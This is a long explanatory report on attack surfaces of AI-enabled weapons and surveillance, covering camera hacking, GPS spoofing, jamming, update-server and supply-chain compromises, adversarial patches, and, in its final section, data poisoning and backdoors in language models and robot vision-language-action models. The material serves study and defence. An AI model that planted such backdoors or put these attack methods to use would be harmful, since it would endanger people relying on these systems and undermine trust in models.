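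Hackers targeted cameras again in 2026. *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026), from the Israeli security company Check Point, reports that attempts to break into cameras rose sharply from February 28 in Israel, Cyprus and four Gulf states, all of which also experienced missile activity linked to Iran. Within about a week, Israel's cyber directorate had counted more than 40 cameras that Iranian and other hostile groups had hacked to gather intelligence, according to Ynet's *Iran trying to hack hundreds of thousands of Israeli security cameras*.

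Check Point Research suggests that such activity could serve as an early warning of missiles. But it also saw a wave of attempts against cameras in Israel and Qatar on January 14 and 15, when Iran feared an American strike. The war didn't start for another six weeks, so a defender who had treated that wave as a warning of imminent attack would have been somewhat too early.

### What AI adds to stolen footage

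Spies could hack cameras long before they could make much use of them. Ten thousand cameras record 240,000 hours of video a day, and watching it all at normal speed would take 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts. An intelligence service without that many people had to know in advance which cameras to watch.

AI removes most of this work. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), another reprint from the Financial Times, describes how searching has changed. Older software offered a few dozen preset searches, such as for a face or a make of car. Tools that let an analyst search video using a description in ordinary language appeared around 2023 and improved greatly about two years later. A European official whose country uses the technology in its cities described it as looking "for behaviour, not objects". An analyst can now ask for two men handing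 each other a bag, or for a car that has passed the same spot several times in a short period.

Some claims about speed come from people who sell these tools, such as a co-founder of the Washington company Airis, who told the newspaper that AI had cut such work from days to minutes. But Iran's experience suggests that analysis had been the bottleneck. Iran also hacked cameras in Israel, but people familiar with the matter said the hacks were of limited use because Iran couldn't process the stream of images. Israel also had human spies and aircraft that could reach Tehran, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of analysis.

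Searching at this scale makes it practical to build patterns of life for many people at once. An attacker can use these patterns to estimate where someone is now or will be, whereas old footage only shows where they were. Suppose a leader is at his compound on half of all days, and a guard's car is parked nearby on nine in ten days when he is there and one in ten when he isn't. Seeing the car raises the probability that he is there from 50 to 90 per cent. Seeing a second guard's car that follows the same odds raises it to about 99 per cent, unless the guards share a roster, in which case the second car adds little information.

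The example also shows why attackers track the people around a target. A leader may avoid phones and vary his route, but dozens of guards, drivers and relatives are unlikely to be as careful. An Israeli official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that guards whom Iran had barred from using phones at work checked them as soon as their shifts ended. The newspaper's sources describe a classified AI platform that searches data from street cameras, payment systems and intercepted communications together, so a person missing from one source may still appear in another.

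The same tools can expose the camera owner's forces. Iran installed new cameras to monitor crowds during protests in December 2025. A regional official told the Financial Times that Israel hacked the streams in real time and learned from them who belonged to the Basij, the paramilitary force that Iran's government uses for internal security. When the Basij set up checkpoints in March 2026, many members had stopped wearing their distinctive camouflage jackets, but Israel could still identify them using traffic and dashboard cameras, car registration numbers and movement patterns recorded by drones.

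Sometimes the owner's cameras have already analysed the video, so the attacker doesn't need any AI. In Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, the security researcher Matt Brown explains that cameras used to send video to a data centre for processing, but many now process it on their own chips. Some transmit a digital representation of each face along with the picture, which lets a computer identify people even when the image is grainy. Brown took apart a number-plate reader and found that it broadcast each car's plate, make and model as well as video. An online search turned up more than 150 such readers streaming openly to the internet.

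For an intruder, a list of plates with times and places is in some ways better than video. It takes up little space and needs no interpretation, and a log covering several months contains the daily routes of everyone who drove past. (Limits on how long the owner keeps such data therefore reduce what a thief can learn.)

Even well-equipped searchers miss people. During the war in Gaza, Israel and its allies looked for the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar partly with software meant to recognise his long stride in a crowd. Israeli soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter. A drone filmed his last moments but failed to identify him because he was wearing goggles and a scarf that covered his ears.

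A prediction can also be wrong about who is in a building. In March 2026 Israel bombed the headquarters of Iran's Assembly of Experts in Qom when dozens of members were expected there to discuss the succession, but they had met online. An Israeli defence official later said the strike was meant to stop the meeting, not to kill the members. Either way, anyone in a building identified from a pattern of life as full of leaders would have been in as much danger as the leaders.

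### Armed police and the wrong person

An attacker can use stolen footage to find a target, or alter the system's data in a way that leads police to hurt someone. Suppose an intruder adds a nurse's number plate to a list of cars linked to armed robbery. The next camera on the nurse's route reads the plate, the software matches it to the list, and the officers who stop the car expect a gun. Testing the cameras or the recognition software would reveal no fault, because both worked correctly and only the list is false. An officer who looks the plate up in the same database will find the forged entry and feel more certain of the threat.

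A false alert can hurt someone only if it is alarming enough to bring armed officers, nobody catches the mistake in time, and the encounter goes badly. A case from a school in Maryland shows how these steps can unfold, although it involved an error rather than an attack.

Baltimore County's public schools use software called Omnilert to search images from about 9,500 school cameras for guns. On October 20, 2025, a student named Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the software sent an alert at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, the safety staff had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17, the principal, who hadn't noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. That officer called the local station, and the first police arrived at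 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found an empty crisp packet. The newspaper reported no physical injury, but he was in therapy a month later.

The state's inspector general for education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the packet, according to The Baltimore Banner. The company blamed the lighting on the packet. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal had opened the video on a phone and enlarged the image, which the investigators noted makes it easy to miss the text message announcing a cancellation. They recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages.

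Human reviewers quickly corrected the alert, but police came anyway because it had also gone to someone outside the review process, and the correction didn't reach that person in time. In the same way, an intruder who planted a false alert wouldn't have to fool the trained reviewers if it also reached a worried person who could call the police directly. The reviewers matter a great deal in this system because fewer than 1% of its thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police.

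### Blinded cameras

An intruder can switch cameras off, replace live video with old footage, or delete one person from a watchlist so that no alarm sounds when that person walks past. As with a disabled anti-drone gun, the attacker has to time the tampering to coincide with a physical attack. Replaced footage and deleted entries give guards no warning, unlike twenty screens going dark at once.

The Tehran operation included something close to this, though it affected phones rather than cameras. According to the Financial Times, Israel disrupted components of about a dozen mobile phone towers near Khamenei's compound, so that phones there seemed busy to callers and possible warnings could not reach the bodyguards. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US joint chiefs of staff, described American cyber-attacks as "blinding Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond". He was speaking about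 clearing the way for the Israeli jets, and nothing in the account indicates that street cameras were among the targets. Both examples show that a capable state will combine an intrusion with a strike, but neither shows that anyone has died because cameras were blinded.

Fear of stolen footage can also lead owners to shut down surveillance they rely on for protection. After Khamenei's death, Russia's security services turned off parts of a special surveillance system that protects Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, two people told the Financial Times. They switched it back on only after engineers had checked it and tried to isolate it from the internet. The shutdown kept hackers from using those parts to track Putin, but it also kept his guards from using them to spot an attacker. The separate network of nearly 300,000 cameras covering the rest of Moscow is harder to isolate. A Ukrainian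 hacker told the newspaper that cameras in the city, even around the Kremlin, "are still working and regularly hacked".

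## Which parts of these systems can be attacked?

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can observe or influence it. An attacker who wants to misdirect a drone can target the satellite signals it navigates by, the laptop that updates it, or the technician who owns the laptop. Counterfeit satellite signals require no access to the drone but affect only receivers within range, whereas a tampered update usually requires a break-in but may reach every drone of a model.

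Many attacks happen at a trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. For example, anyone with a transmitter can send a radio signal, but once a receiver has turned that signal into a position, the autopilot steers by it.

### Satellite navigation

In satellite navigation systems such as the American GPS, satellites about 20,000 kilometres away send precise time signals, and a receiver calculates its location by comparing how long several of them took to arrive (Associated Press, *Stray Ukrainian drones over Europe as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports*, 2026). These signals are faint when they reach the ground. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a signal from a transmitter 20 kilometres away, a thousand times closer than the satellites, would arrive a million times stronger if sent with the same power.

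Jamming drowns out the signals from navigation satellites, so the receiver can't work out where it is. Spoofing imitates those signals, so the receiver works out a wrong position and reports it as normal. A drone can react to jamming, for instance by turning back, because it detects the loss of signal, which it can't do when it is spoofed.

When false signals shift the position that a drone's receiver reports, the autopilot steers the drone off course. It compares the reported position with the planned one and steers to close the gap. If the drone's true position is *x* and the false signals add an error *e*, the receiver reports *x* + *e*. The autopilot steers until this equals the planned position *p*, which puts the drone at *p* − *e*. For example, if the receiver places the drone five kilometres too far east, the autopilot flies it five kilometres too far west, while the flight log shows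 it on course.

A drone can detect a false satellite position by comparing it with a second estimate. Motion sensors let the drone estimate its position from its own turns and accelerations, and a sudden jump in the satellite position would contradict that estimate. But the estimate drifts during a long flight, so the autopilot has to tolerate some disagreement. Experts cited in Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* say that Russian spoofing changes a drone's path gradually, without triggering corrections. Position estimates based on stored pictures of the terrain, like those in the Zaporizhzhia drone, don't drift. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia's Geran drones can now navigate using such pictures too.

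### The Texas demonstration

In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas gave the first clear public proof that spoofing could take over a drone. They tested a transmitter at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as the university's own unmodified drone, about a metre and a half long and similar to those police forces used.

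The drone hovered about 18 metres above the ground, 620 metres from the transmitter. (The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) gives the distance as about a kilometre.) Once the receiver accepted the false signals, the team made it report movement that wasn't happening, and the autopilot moved the drone the opposite way to compensate. The last three times the team captured the receiver, it reported that the drone was rising, so the drone dropped. A safety pilot stood by to stop it drifting out of control.

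This drone dropped even though it measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported. Its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to estimate height, so a false speed was enough to make the estimate wrong. An independent sensor therefore protects a drone only if the software doesn't combine the sensor's readings with false data.

The team controlled the drone only for short periods. Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to fly it precisely, because that requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres at every moment. They estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build a comparable spoofing transmitter from scratch with a year's work.

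The test drone relied on civilian signals, which anyone can imitate. The American RQ-170 should have been using encrypted military signals, so Shepard and colleagues considered Iran's claim to have spoofed it "highly questionable". They also mention other experts' conjecture that the aircraft might have switched to civilian signals after someone jammed the military ones. Nobody has confirmed this, but it illustrates a common design weakness. If a backup is easier to deceive than the main system, an attacker can gain by disabling the main system first.

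### Satellite interference in current wars

States now interfere with satellite navigation across whole regions. United24 Media's *Baltic GPS Disruption Reportedly Traced to Russian Electronic Warfare Sites* reports that scientists used data from hundreds of flights and ships to trace interference in 2025 to two places in Kaliningrad, both within a kilometre of known Russian electronic warfare sites. By then Russia increasingly preferred spoofing to jamming. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) describes a map that shows interference along almost all of NATO's eastern flank on November 3, 2026.

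Interference also affects bystanders, because a transmitter reaches every receiver in range that uses the same signals. In August 2026 the crew of a cargo ship in the Baltic reported losing GPS for about 24 hours. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz affects up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation.

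It is less certain what sent each stray Ukrainian drone into the Baltic states. After the strike on the Latvian oil depot in May 2026, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) called the statement the strongest public confirmation yet of the tactic. But Ukraine would rather blame Russia than its own route planning, and outside analysts are more careful. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026) calls electronic warfare the likely cause of the March crashes, and the Wilson Center's *The Drone Revolution* says that Russian forces "presumably" sent the false signal in May.

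Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, is even more cautious, listing human and technical errors in setting routes as possible causes alongside Russian air defences, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Thousands of drones attacked nearby Russian targets over the same period, so the 39 that strayed into Estonia are a small share that either ordinary faults or occasional spoofing could explain. The Russian transmitters are well documented and probably account for many of the diversions, but there is usually no proof that they diverted any particular drone.

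The Latvian case may also have involved a second error. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for autonomous systems, suggested that the drones were searching for a programmed target and mistook the depot's tanks for similar ones in Russia. Kyiv Post reports that Latvian officials had no confirmation of this. If Kairišs is right, interference brought the drones to the wrong country, and their own software then misidentified the tanks as their target.

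Defensive jamming can have a similar effect. On December 2, 2026, 29 Russian jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and injuring 47. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says the city's defenders had blocked satellite navigation and the drones' radio links. The drones then relied on their onboard targeting and struck more or less at random.

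This is one official's account, published the same day, and nobody can know how many people the drones would have killed if they had reached their intended targets. But it suggests asking what any autonomous weapon does when it loses its signals, because a drone that turns back is much less dangerous to the people below than one that starts searching for its own target.

### Cameras, radar and other sensors

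An attacker can deceive other sensors by changing what they measure, for instance by covering a camera, dazzling it or putting up a decoy. The attacker or a device usually has to be nearby, and the trick affects only the sensors that face it. (Some alterations exploit the way AI models in particular read images.)

An attacker can also replace the data on its way from the sensor to the software. This requires access to the network or the recording equipment, but one success may affect every camera connected to it. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* warns that generative AI can produce false video, heat readings or lidar data consistent enough to get past software that looks for anomalies. This warning comes from the research literature, not from a reported attack on a weapon. False data could make an occupied corridor look empty to guards, or make an anti-drone gun fire at nothing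 while the real drone approaches.

### Radio links

In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares a drone's radio link to a song playing from a speaker. Secret says the simplest way to jam it is to transmit a stronger signal, like using a bigger speaker. If the listener can still pick out the words of an Eminem song, it helps to play another rapper at the same speed, which corresponds to jamming with a signal that resembles the original.

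The physical effect depends on what the drone's makers programmed it to do when the link fails. Some drones fly on. Others return to the last place where they had a stable signal. The officer's unit exploits this by switching its jammer on and off, which sends the drone back and forth until it runs out of fuel. The return function is meant to save a drone that loses its connection, but it also lets an outsider influence where the drone goes.

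A false command can do more than jamming if the drone accepts it. For a time, Secret's unit could pose as a drone's operator and send an order that made the drone disconnect and fall to the ground. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the messages, while authentication lets the drone check who sent them, usually by means of a code that only someone with the secret key can compute. Each order should also carry a fresh number so that an attacker can't record a genuine order and reuse it later, but none of these measures stops jamming.

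One jammer can affect every drone within range that uses the same frequencies, while a false command works only on models that share the weakness. Beskrestnov says that Ukraine's electronic warfare systems can't bring down a Shahed or steer it to a chosen area, so success against one model is little evidence of success against another. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst quoted by Laichter and Moroziuk, considers every advantage in this contest temporary. For example, Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate during 2026 despite Ukrainian countermeasures.

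### Onboard software

An attacker who can rewrite a weapon's onboard software can change almost anything the weapon does, including its route, its list of targets and its response to a stop order. The attacker can get in through physical access to the weapon, a software update, or a flaw in the code that processes incoming messages. Physical tampering affects one unit at a time. A flaw in shared code can expose many units, but the attacker still has to get a message to each one.

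The Russian "1001" software shows how much a person with physical access to a drone can change. Volunteers wrote it to replace the firmware (the built-in software that controls a device) of consumer drones made by the Chinese company DJI. It removed DJI's limits on height and distance, ignored no-fly zones and switched off the signal that identifies the drone to detectors. DJI had built in those limits to keep its drones out of places where they could do harm, but they failed because the drones' owners wanted to remove them. Zeniewski describes the security features of most consumer models as rudimentary. Military drones are better protected, but an enemy who captures one also has time alone with the hardware.

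### Command software

An attacker can get a false report into command software without hacking it. For example, anyone who passes as a helpful resident can send one to Ukraine's Delta system through its chatbots. The harm then depends on whether someone checks the report against drone video before a crew fires.

An intruder with a valid login could also move a friendly unit on the map, delete an enemy one or see where everyone is. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that in 2022 Ukraine accused Russian hackers of targeting Delta with malware designed to steal information. Ukrainian officials said they had stopped that campaign during its preparation, but that attacks on Delta continued.

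The damage from one stolen login depends on how much each user can see and change. In 2025 an internal US Army memo criticised an early version of NGC2, the Army's new command platform, for not controlling this access.

### Update servers and the "1001" breach

In July 2025 hackers broke into the servers that distributed the drone software "1001". Russian Hackers for the Front, the volunteer group behind it, had never offered it for public download. Owners had to take their drones to a service centre, where a technician installed the software from a laptop, called a terminal, that the group supplied. Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, thinks the group chose this method to keep the software away from civilians and Ukrainians. By August 2024 there were more than 400 such centres across Russia and near the front.

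The hackers displayed false messages on the terminals and then shut the servers down. The group told the centres to disconnect their terminals, which stopped installations. The group called the risk that the hackers had altered the firmware "extremely low", and later said it had checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes.

That assurance comes from the group whose security had just failed. The check also covered only one week, so it would have missed any earlier changes if the hackers had been inside for longer. But hackers who had planted something in the firmware would have had little reason to announce themselves on every screen.

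The group claimed to have modified about 200,000 drones by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. Sam Bendett, an expert on the Russian military, had questioned an earlier figure, and nobody outside the group can verify any of them. Shakirov finds the figures plausible because they amount to about 500 drones a day, or one or two per service centre. If they are right, each day of the shutdown kept up to about 500 drones from getting the software. Russia could still convert some drones using other modifications, and the effect on the fighting is unknown.

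Nobody claimed responsibility for the attack. Shakirov considers Ukrainian military intelligence a reasonable guess, partly because it had claimed a similar operation. In February 2024, an attack on COS Project, another Russian volunteer group, kept users from updating their drone controllers. Both Ukrainian military intelligence and a group called the IT Army of Ukraine claimed responsibility for that attack.

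Update systems concentrate risk because they change the software on many devices at once. A drone may reject a strange radio command, but its makers designed it to accept updates, and an update can replace the code that rejects such commands. If a tampered update were installed on 500 drones a day and went unnoticed for ten days, it would reach 5,000 drones without the attacker having to handle each one.

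Developers can reduce the risk by adding a digital signature to each update, which they compute with a secret key and each device checks before installing the update. A hacker who controls only the distribution server can then block updates but can't forge them. If the hacker also gets into the computer that holds the key, the devices will accept whatever the hacker signs. The "1001" attack, as far as anyone knows, only interrupted distribution. In the Quantum Systems case of October 2026, attackers reportedly did something more dangerous and got malware into an update for mission-planning software.

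A tampered software update can reach only devices that still receive updates. A small attack drone may visit a service centre once and be destroyed within days, so a tampered update would mostly affect drones that arrive after the break-in. Police cameras stay in place for years and repeatedly fetch new software, so a single bad update could reach nearly all of them.

### Parts, suppliers and the exploding pagers

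On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. Together, the blasts killed more than 30 people, including two children, and injured around 3,000. Two months later, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that Israel was responsible for the pager explosions.

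Israel had supplied Hezbollah with pagers that already had explosives hidden inside, through companies that looked like ordinary sellers. Early speculation that hackers had made the batteries overheat was wrong. A radio message set the pagers off, and no one had to break into them or exploit a flaw in their software, so better passwords or encryption would not have prevented the attack. Hezbollah had turned to pagers partly because they seemed harder to track than mobile phones, and this precaution gave Israel the chance to supply the rigged ones.

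The pagers contained no AI, but armies that buy drones and cameras face the same problem. DJI has stopped selling to both Russia and Ukraine, and The Record notes that both typically get its drones through third parties. Someone could swap a component at any intermediary, and the final buyer may not know who all the intermediaries were. Taking apart a few units reveals tampering only if the sample includes an altered unit and the inspector knows what a genuine one looks like inside. If one unit in twenty were altered, an inspector who opened 20 at random would find no altered ones about 36 per cent of the time.

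Compromised components can enter these systems through software as well as hardware. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* cites a 2025 case in which an update to a small program that connects AI assistants with email secretly sent copies of every message to an attacker. A similar component in command software could leak soldiers' positions while the software appeared to work normally. Attackers can take years to gain access to the supply chain, but one success can affect a whole batch or every customer.

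### Operators and maintainers

An attacker can bribe the people who run or repair these systems, steal their passwords, or trick them into doing something that looks like part of the job. Technicians tend to believe a screen they use every day, so the hackers who put false messages on the "1001" terminals could have tricked them by using the same screens to give instructions.

AI has made impersonation easier. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* warns that a cloned voice can imitate an authorised operator, and that fake evidence can persuade a human supervisor to approve a dangerous action. Some checks on recordings take 15 to 20 seconds. A headquarters can wait that long before it accepts a spoken order to launch, but the crew of an anti-drone gun probably can't.

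An attacker who deceives one person can affect whatever that person controls. A drone pilot may control only one aircraft, but a maintainer may connect the same laptop to dozens of drones in a week, and an administrator may have access to every camera in a city.

### The attack surfaces compared

The table summarises typical cases. The reach of a real attack depends on the design of the system.

| Part | What an attacker could change | Access needed | Units one success could reach | Possible physical effect |
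|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Reported position and time | A transmitter within range | All vulnerable receivers in the area | A drone or ship goes to the wrong place |
| Other sensors | The scene, or the data from it | Presence nearby, or access to the network | One sensor, or all on the network | A gun fires at nothing; guards miss an intruder |
| Radio links | Whether orders arrive, or which orders the drone accepts | A transmitter within range; for false orders, a weak or stolen key | Drones in range on the same frequencies or of the same model | A drone crashes, turns back or can't be stopped |
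| Onboard software | Route, targets, response to a stop order | The device itself, an update or a flaw in the code | One unit by hand; a whole model through a shared flaw | A weapon attacks the wrong people or fails to fire |
| Command software | The shared map, reports and orders | A login, a break-in or a trusted source of reports | Every unit that uses the picture | Crews fire on friendly troops or civilians |
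| Update servers | The software on each device, or whether it gets any | A break-in; for forged updates, often the signing key too | Every device that takes the update | Many weapons or cameras fail or misbehave together |
| Parts and suppliers | Components, hidden contents, built-in code | A place in the supply chain | A batch, or every customer | Devices fail, leak locations or explode |
| Operators and maintainers | Settings, approvals, repairs | Bribery, deception or a stolen login | Whatever the person controls | Someone approves a wrong strike or disables a defence |

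## How can the AI itself be deceived or corrupted?

Jamming and stolen passwords work against almost any computerised system, but software that has learned from examples has additional weaknesses. An attacker can exploit some of them without breaking into anything. A printed pattern on a car roof may hide the car from an overhead camera, and a few hundred altered files in a training set may give a model behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal.

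### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. A recognition model uses these numbers to calculate a score for each label it covers, such as "tank" or "bus", and outputs the label with the highest score. Before the model is used, a training program adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the scores fit the labels that people have given to thousands of images.

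A decision boundary separates the images a classifier labels as tanks from those it labels as buses. At the boundary, the two scores are equal. Training places it fairly well for ordinary photographs, because the training set contains many of them. For images unlike any in the set, such as a bus covered in a strange pattern, the boundary's position is largely arbitrary.

Very small changes can also push an ordinary photograph across the boundary if they all shift the model's scores in the same direction. Suppose the score for "tank" exceeds the score for "bus" by some margin, and that a slight change to the *i*-th number in the image changes the margin by *wᵢ* times as much. An attacker who knows these values can shift every number by a tiny amount *ε* in whichever direction reduces the margin, lowering it by *ε* × (|*w₁*| + |*w₂*| + … + |*wₙ*|). A small colour image contains about 150,000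 numbers. If every *w* is 0.01 in size and every shift is 0.01, the margin falls by 15. Random shifts of the same size would typically change it by only about 0.04, because most cancel out. A model can therefore classify a grainy picture correctly but misclassify one that looks flawless to a person.

### What the attacker has to know

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it. To calculate the alteration, the attacker needs the model's weights or a good substitute. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the whole model, and black-box if the attacker can't see inside it.

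In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report from the American research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. Their simple model sorted small photographs into ten classes with 73 per cent accuracy. White-box alterations cut that to 8 per cent. For the black-box attack, they gathered different training images, trained a substitute model with a different design, and calculated the alterations on the substitute. Accuracy still fell to 18 per cent, or to 20 per cent when they blurred the substitute's training images.

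Random guessing among ten classes would be right about 10 per cent of the time, so secrecy preserved very little accuracy. Attacks transfer between models because models trained on similar images tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. However, the researchers altered image files directly and warn that results may differ for other models.

A drone's recognition model may not stay secret in a war. Anyone who recovers a wrecked drone whose data is unencrypted, such as a Molniya, could copy the model and plan a white-box attack on every drone that runs the same version.

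### Printed patterns seen from above

An attacker who can't edit the image files can still change what the camera sees. A common method is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to confuse an object detector (a model that draws a box around each object in a picture and gives it a confidence score). *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen et al., 2021) reported that patches placed on and near cars significantly reduced a detector's performance on overhead images.

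A team mostly from RAND got a very different result in the Californian desert. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) filmed a Jeep from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attacked the detectors with full knowledge of how they worked, and patches added digitally to the images were effective. The researchers then printed patches up to 1.2 metres wide and fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route. They found no frame in 22 video sequences in which a printed patch worked as intended. However, the RAND report, which apparently describes the same flights, shows the detectors marking the Jeep as two objects at about 100 feet (30 metres), an effect that disappeared higher up.

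Scale probably explains much of the failure. In a digital test, shrinking a patch by about a tenth cancelled its effect. Yet the researchers designed some patches on satellite images at a scale equivalent to 48 metres on the ground, then printed them 1.2 metres wide. They designed only one patch to withstand changes in size. They also trained their detectors with limited resources, so the experiment is weak evidence of what attackers or defenders could do at their best.

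Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report more success, again for an attacker who knows the whole model. A poster covering much of a car's roof reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its usual level when the camera was 40 metres up. At 60 metres, the results ranged from 21 per cent in one test in the shade to 75 per cent in another in the sun. They credit their table of field results to an earlier work, so the measurements may not be new, and their detector, YOLOv3, is old.

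The digital tests were a poor guide to performance in the field. Strips placed around the car worked best on image files, where they cut the detector's confidence by 86 per cent, but in the street they cut it by only 25 to 57 per cent. Part of the effect came simply from covering the car. A random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's score on a standard 100-point accuracy scale from 56 to 20, while the designed pattern lowered it to 6.

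Any patch becomes less effective with distance, because its width in pixels shrinks in proportion. To look the same to the same camera, a pattern that is one metre wide at 60 metres would have to be 100 metres wide at six kilometres. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding something from distant military aircraft would take patterns at least the size of football fields. However, a stronger zoom lens restores some of the patch's width in pixels, and a drone that dives on its target has to pass through the distances at which patches have worked.

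### From a single frame to a whole system

A weapon's software usually has more than one image to work from. The RAND report calculates that if a patch worked in 99 frames out of 100, video software would still identify a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, which is often enough to track it. This may overstate the software's reliability, since a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, and the software may miss the vehicle for many frames in a row.

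Tests on commercial cars show that a complete system can resist many attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models against published methods of hiding traffic signs, without inside knowledge of the cars' software. The attacks worked in 2 of 30 combinations of sign, method, substitute model and car, a success rate of about 7 per cent, compared with an average of 52 per cent in the original papers. However, an attack that worked could be completely reliable.

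One likely reason is that the cars' software keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the software could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments and they are independent. A hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each moment succeeds only 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). A false-sign attack that works 10 per cent of the time at each moment succeeds 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

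A military tracker with a similar memory would be easier to fool with false targets than to blind to real ones. RAND's sceptical findings apply only to the harder of these two attacks, because the report examined ways to hide objects and left decoys for later work. A false target might cause an anti-drone gun to waste ammunition or shoot at something harmless.

Movement can also help the attacker. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked camera drones that follow a person, which some American police forces use. Such a drone keeps its distance by keeping the person the same size in the picture. A patterned umbrella made the tracking software mistake a small area of the pattern for the whole person, so the drone flew closer to compensate. When the attacker had full knowledge of the tracking model, an improved version of the attack brought the drone within half a metre in every run,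 although someone carried the drone by hand for safety.

The researchers then tested three consumer drones whose software they couldn't inspect, flying each ten times. One drone, which started 12 metres away, came within nine metres on six flights, close enough for a net gun to catch it, but never crashed. The other two, which normally follow at about two metres, crashed on six and eight flights. Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on these products, so the attack can transfer to unfamiliar software, but not reliably. An attacker who can buy the same drone can keep trying patterns until one works.

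Xie and colleagues also tested a published defence that raises an alarm when the tracked object moves implausibly. It detected 61 per cent of the basic attacks but only 3 per cent of attacks redesigned to evade it. Testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it can therefore greatly overstate how well it works.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker does not need to be near the weapon but must get the altered data into the training set, perhaps years before anyone uses the model. The aim is often a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a poisoned detector might recognise every vehicle except those with a certain marking.

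*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) showed that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean data. This contradicts the assumption in earlier research that an attacker controls some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If a fixed percentage were necessary, the largest models would have required about 5,000 poisoned documents. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a model to a particular job.

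In this experiment the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so they showed how few poisoned documents are enough, but not how hard it would be to get them past a developer who screens the data. Screening is harder for text collected from the open web than for an army's own archive of drone video. Also, 250 pictures might not be enough to corrupt a drone's recognition model, which learns from different material in a different way.

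More recent experiments test attacks on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and directly produce a robot's movements. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1 per cent of the demonstrations from which such models learn to handle objects. On one set of benchmark tasks, the attack achieved its target 86.4 per cent of the time, while the model still completed 95.2 per cent of its normal tasks. The attacker needs more access than the 1 per cent figure suggests, because the method also requires control over how the model learns from the data. The attack therefore fits a dishonest supplier better than an outsider who can only add a few recordings to someone else's data.

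The trigger can be the position of a robot's arm when a task begins, as in *State Backdoor* (2026), so a guard who inspected the scene for suspicious objects would find none. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in tests with five models and five real-world tasks, without harming normal performance.

Backdoors also give an attacker finer control than adversarial patterns do. *AttackVLA* (2025), which tested attacks in simulation and on physical robots, argues that poisoned training can teach a model a new sequence of movements. An adversarial pattern can only use what the model can already do.

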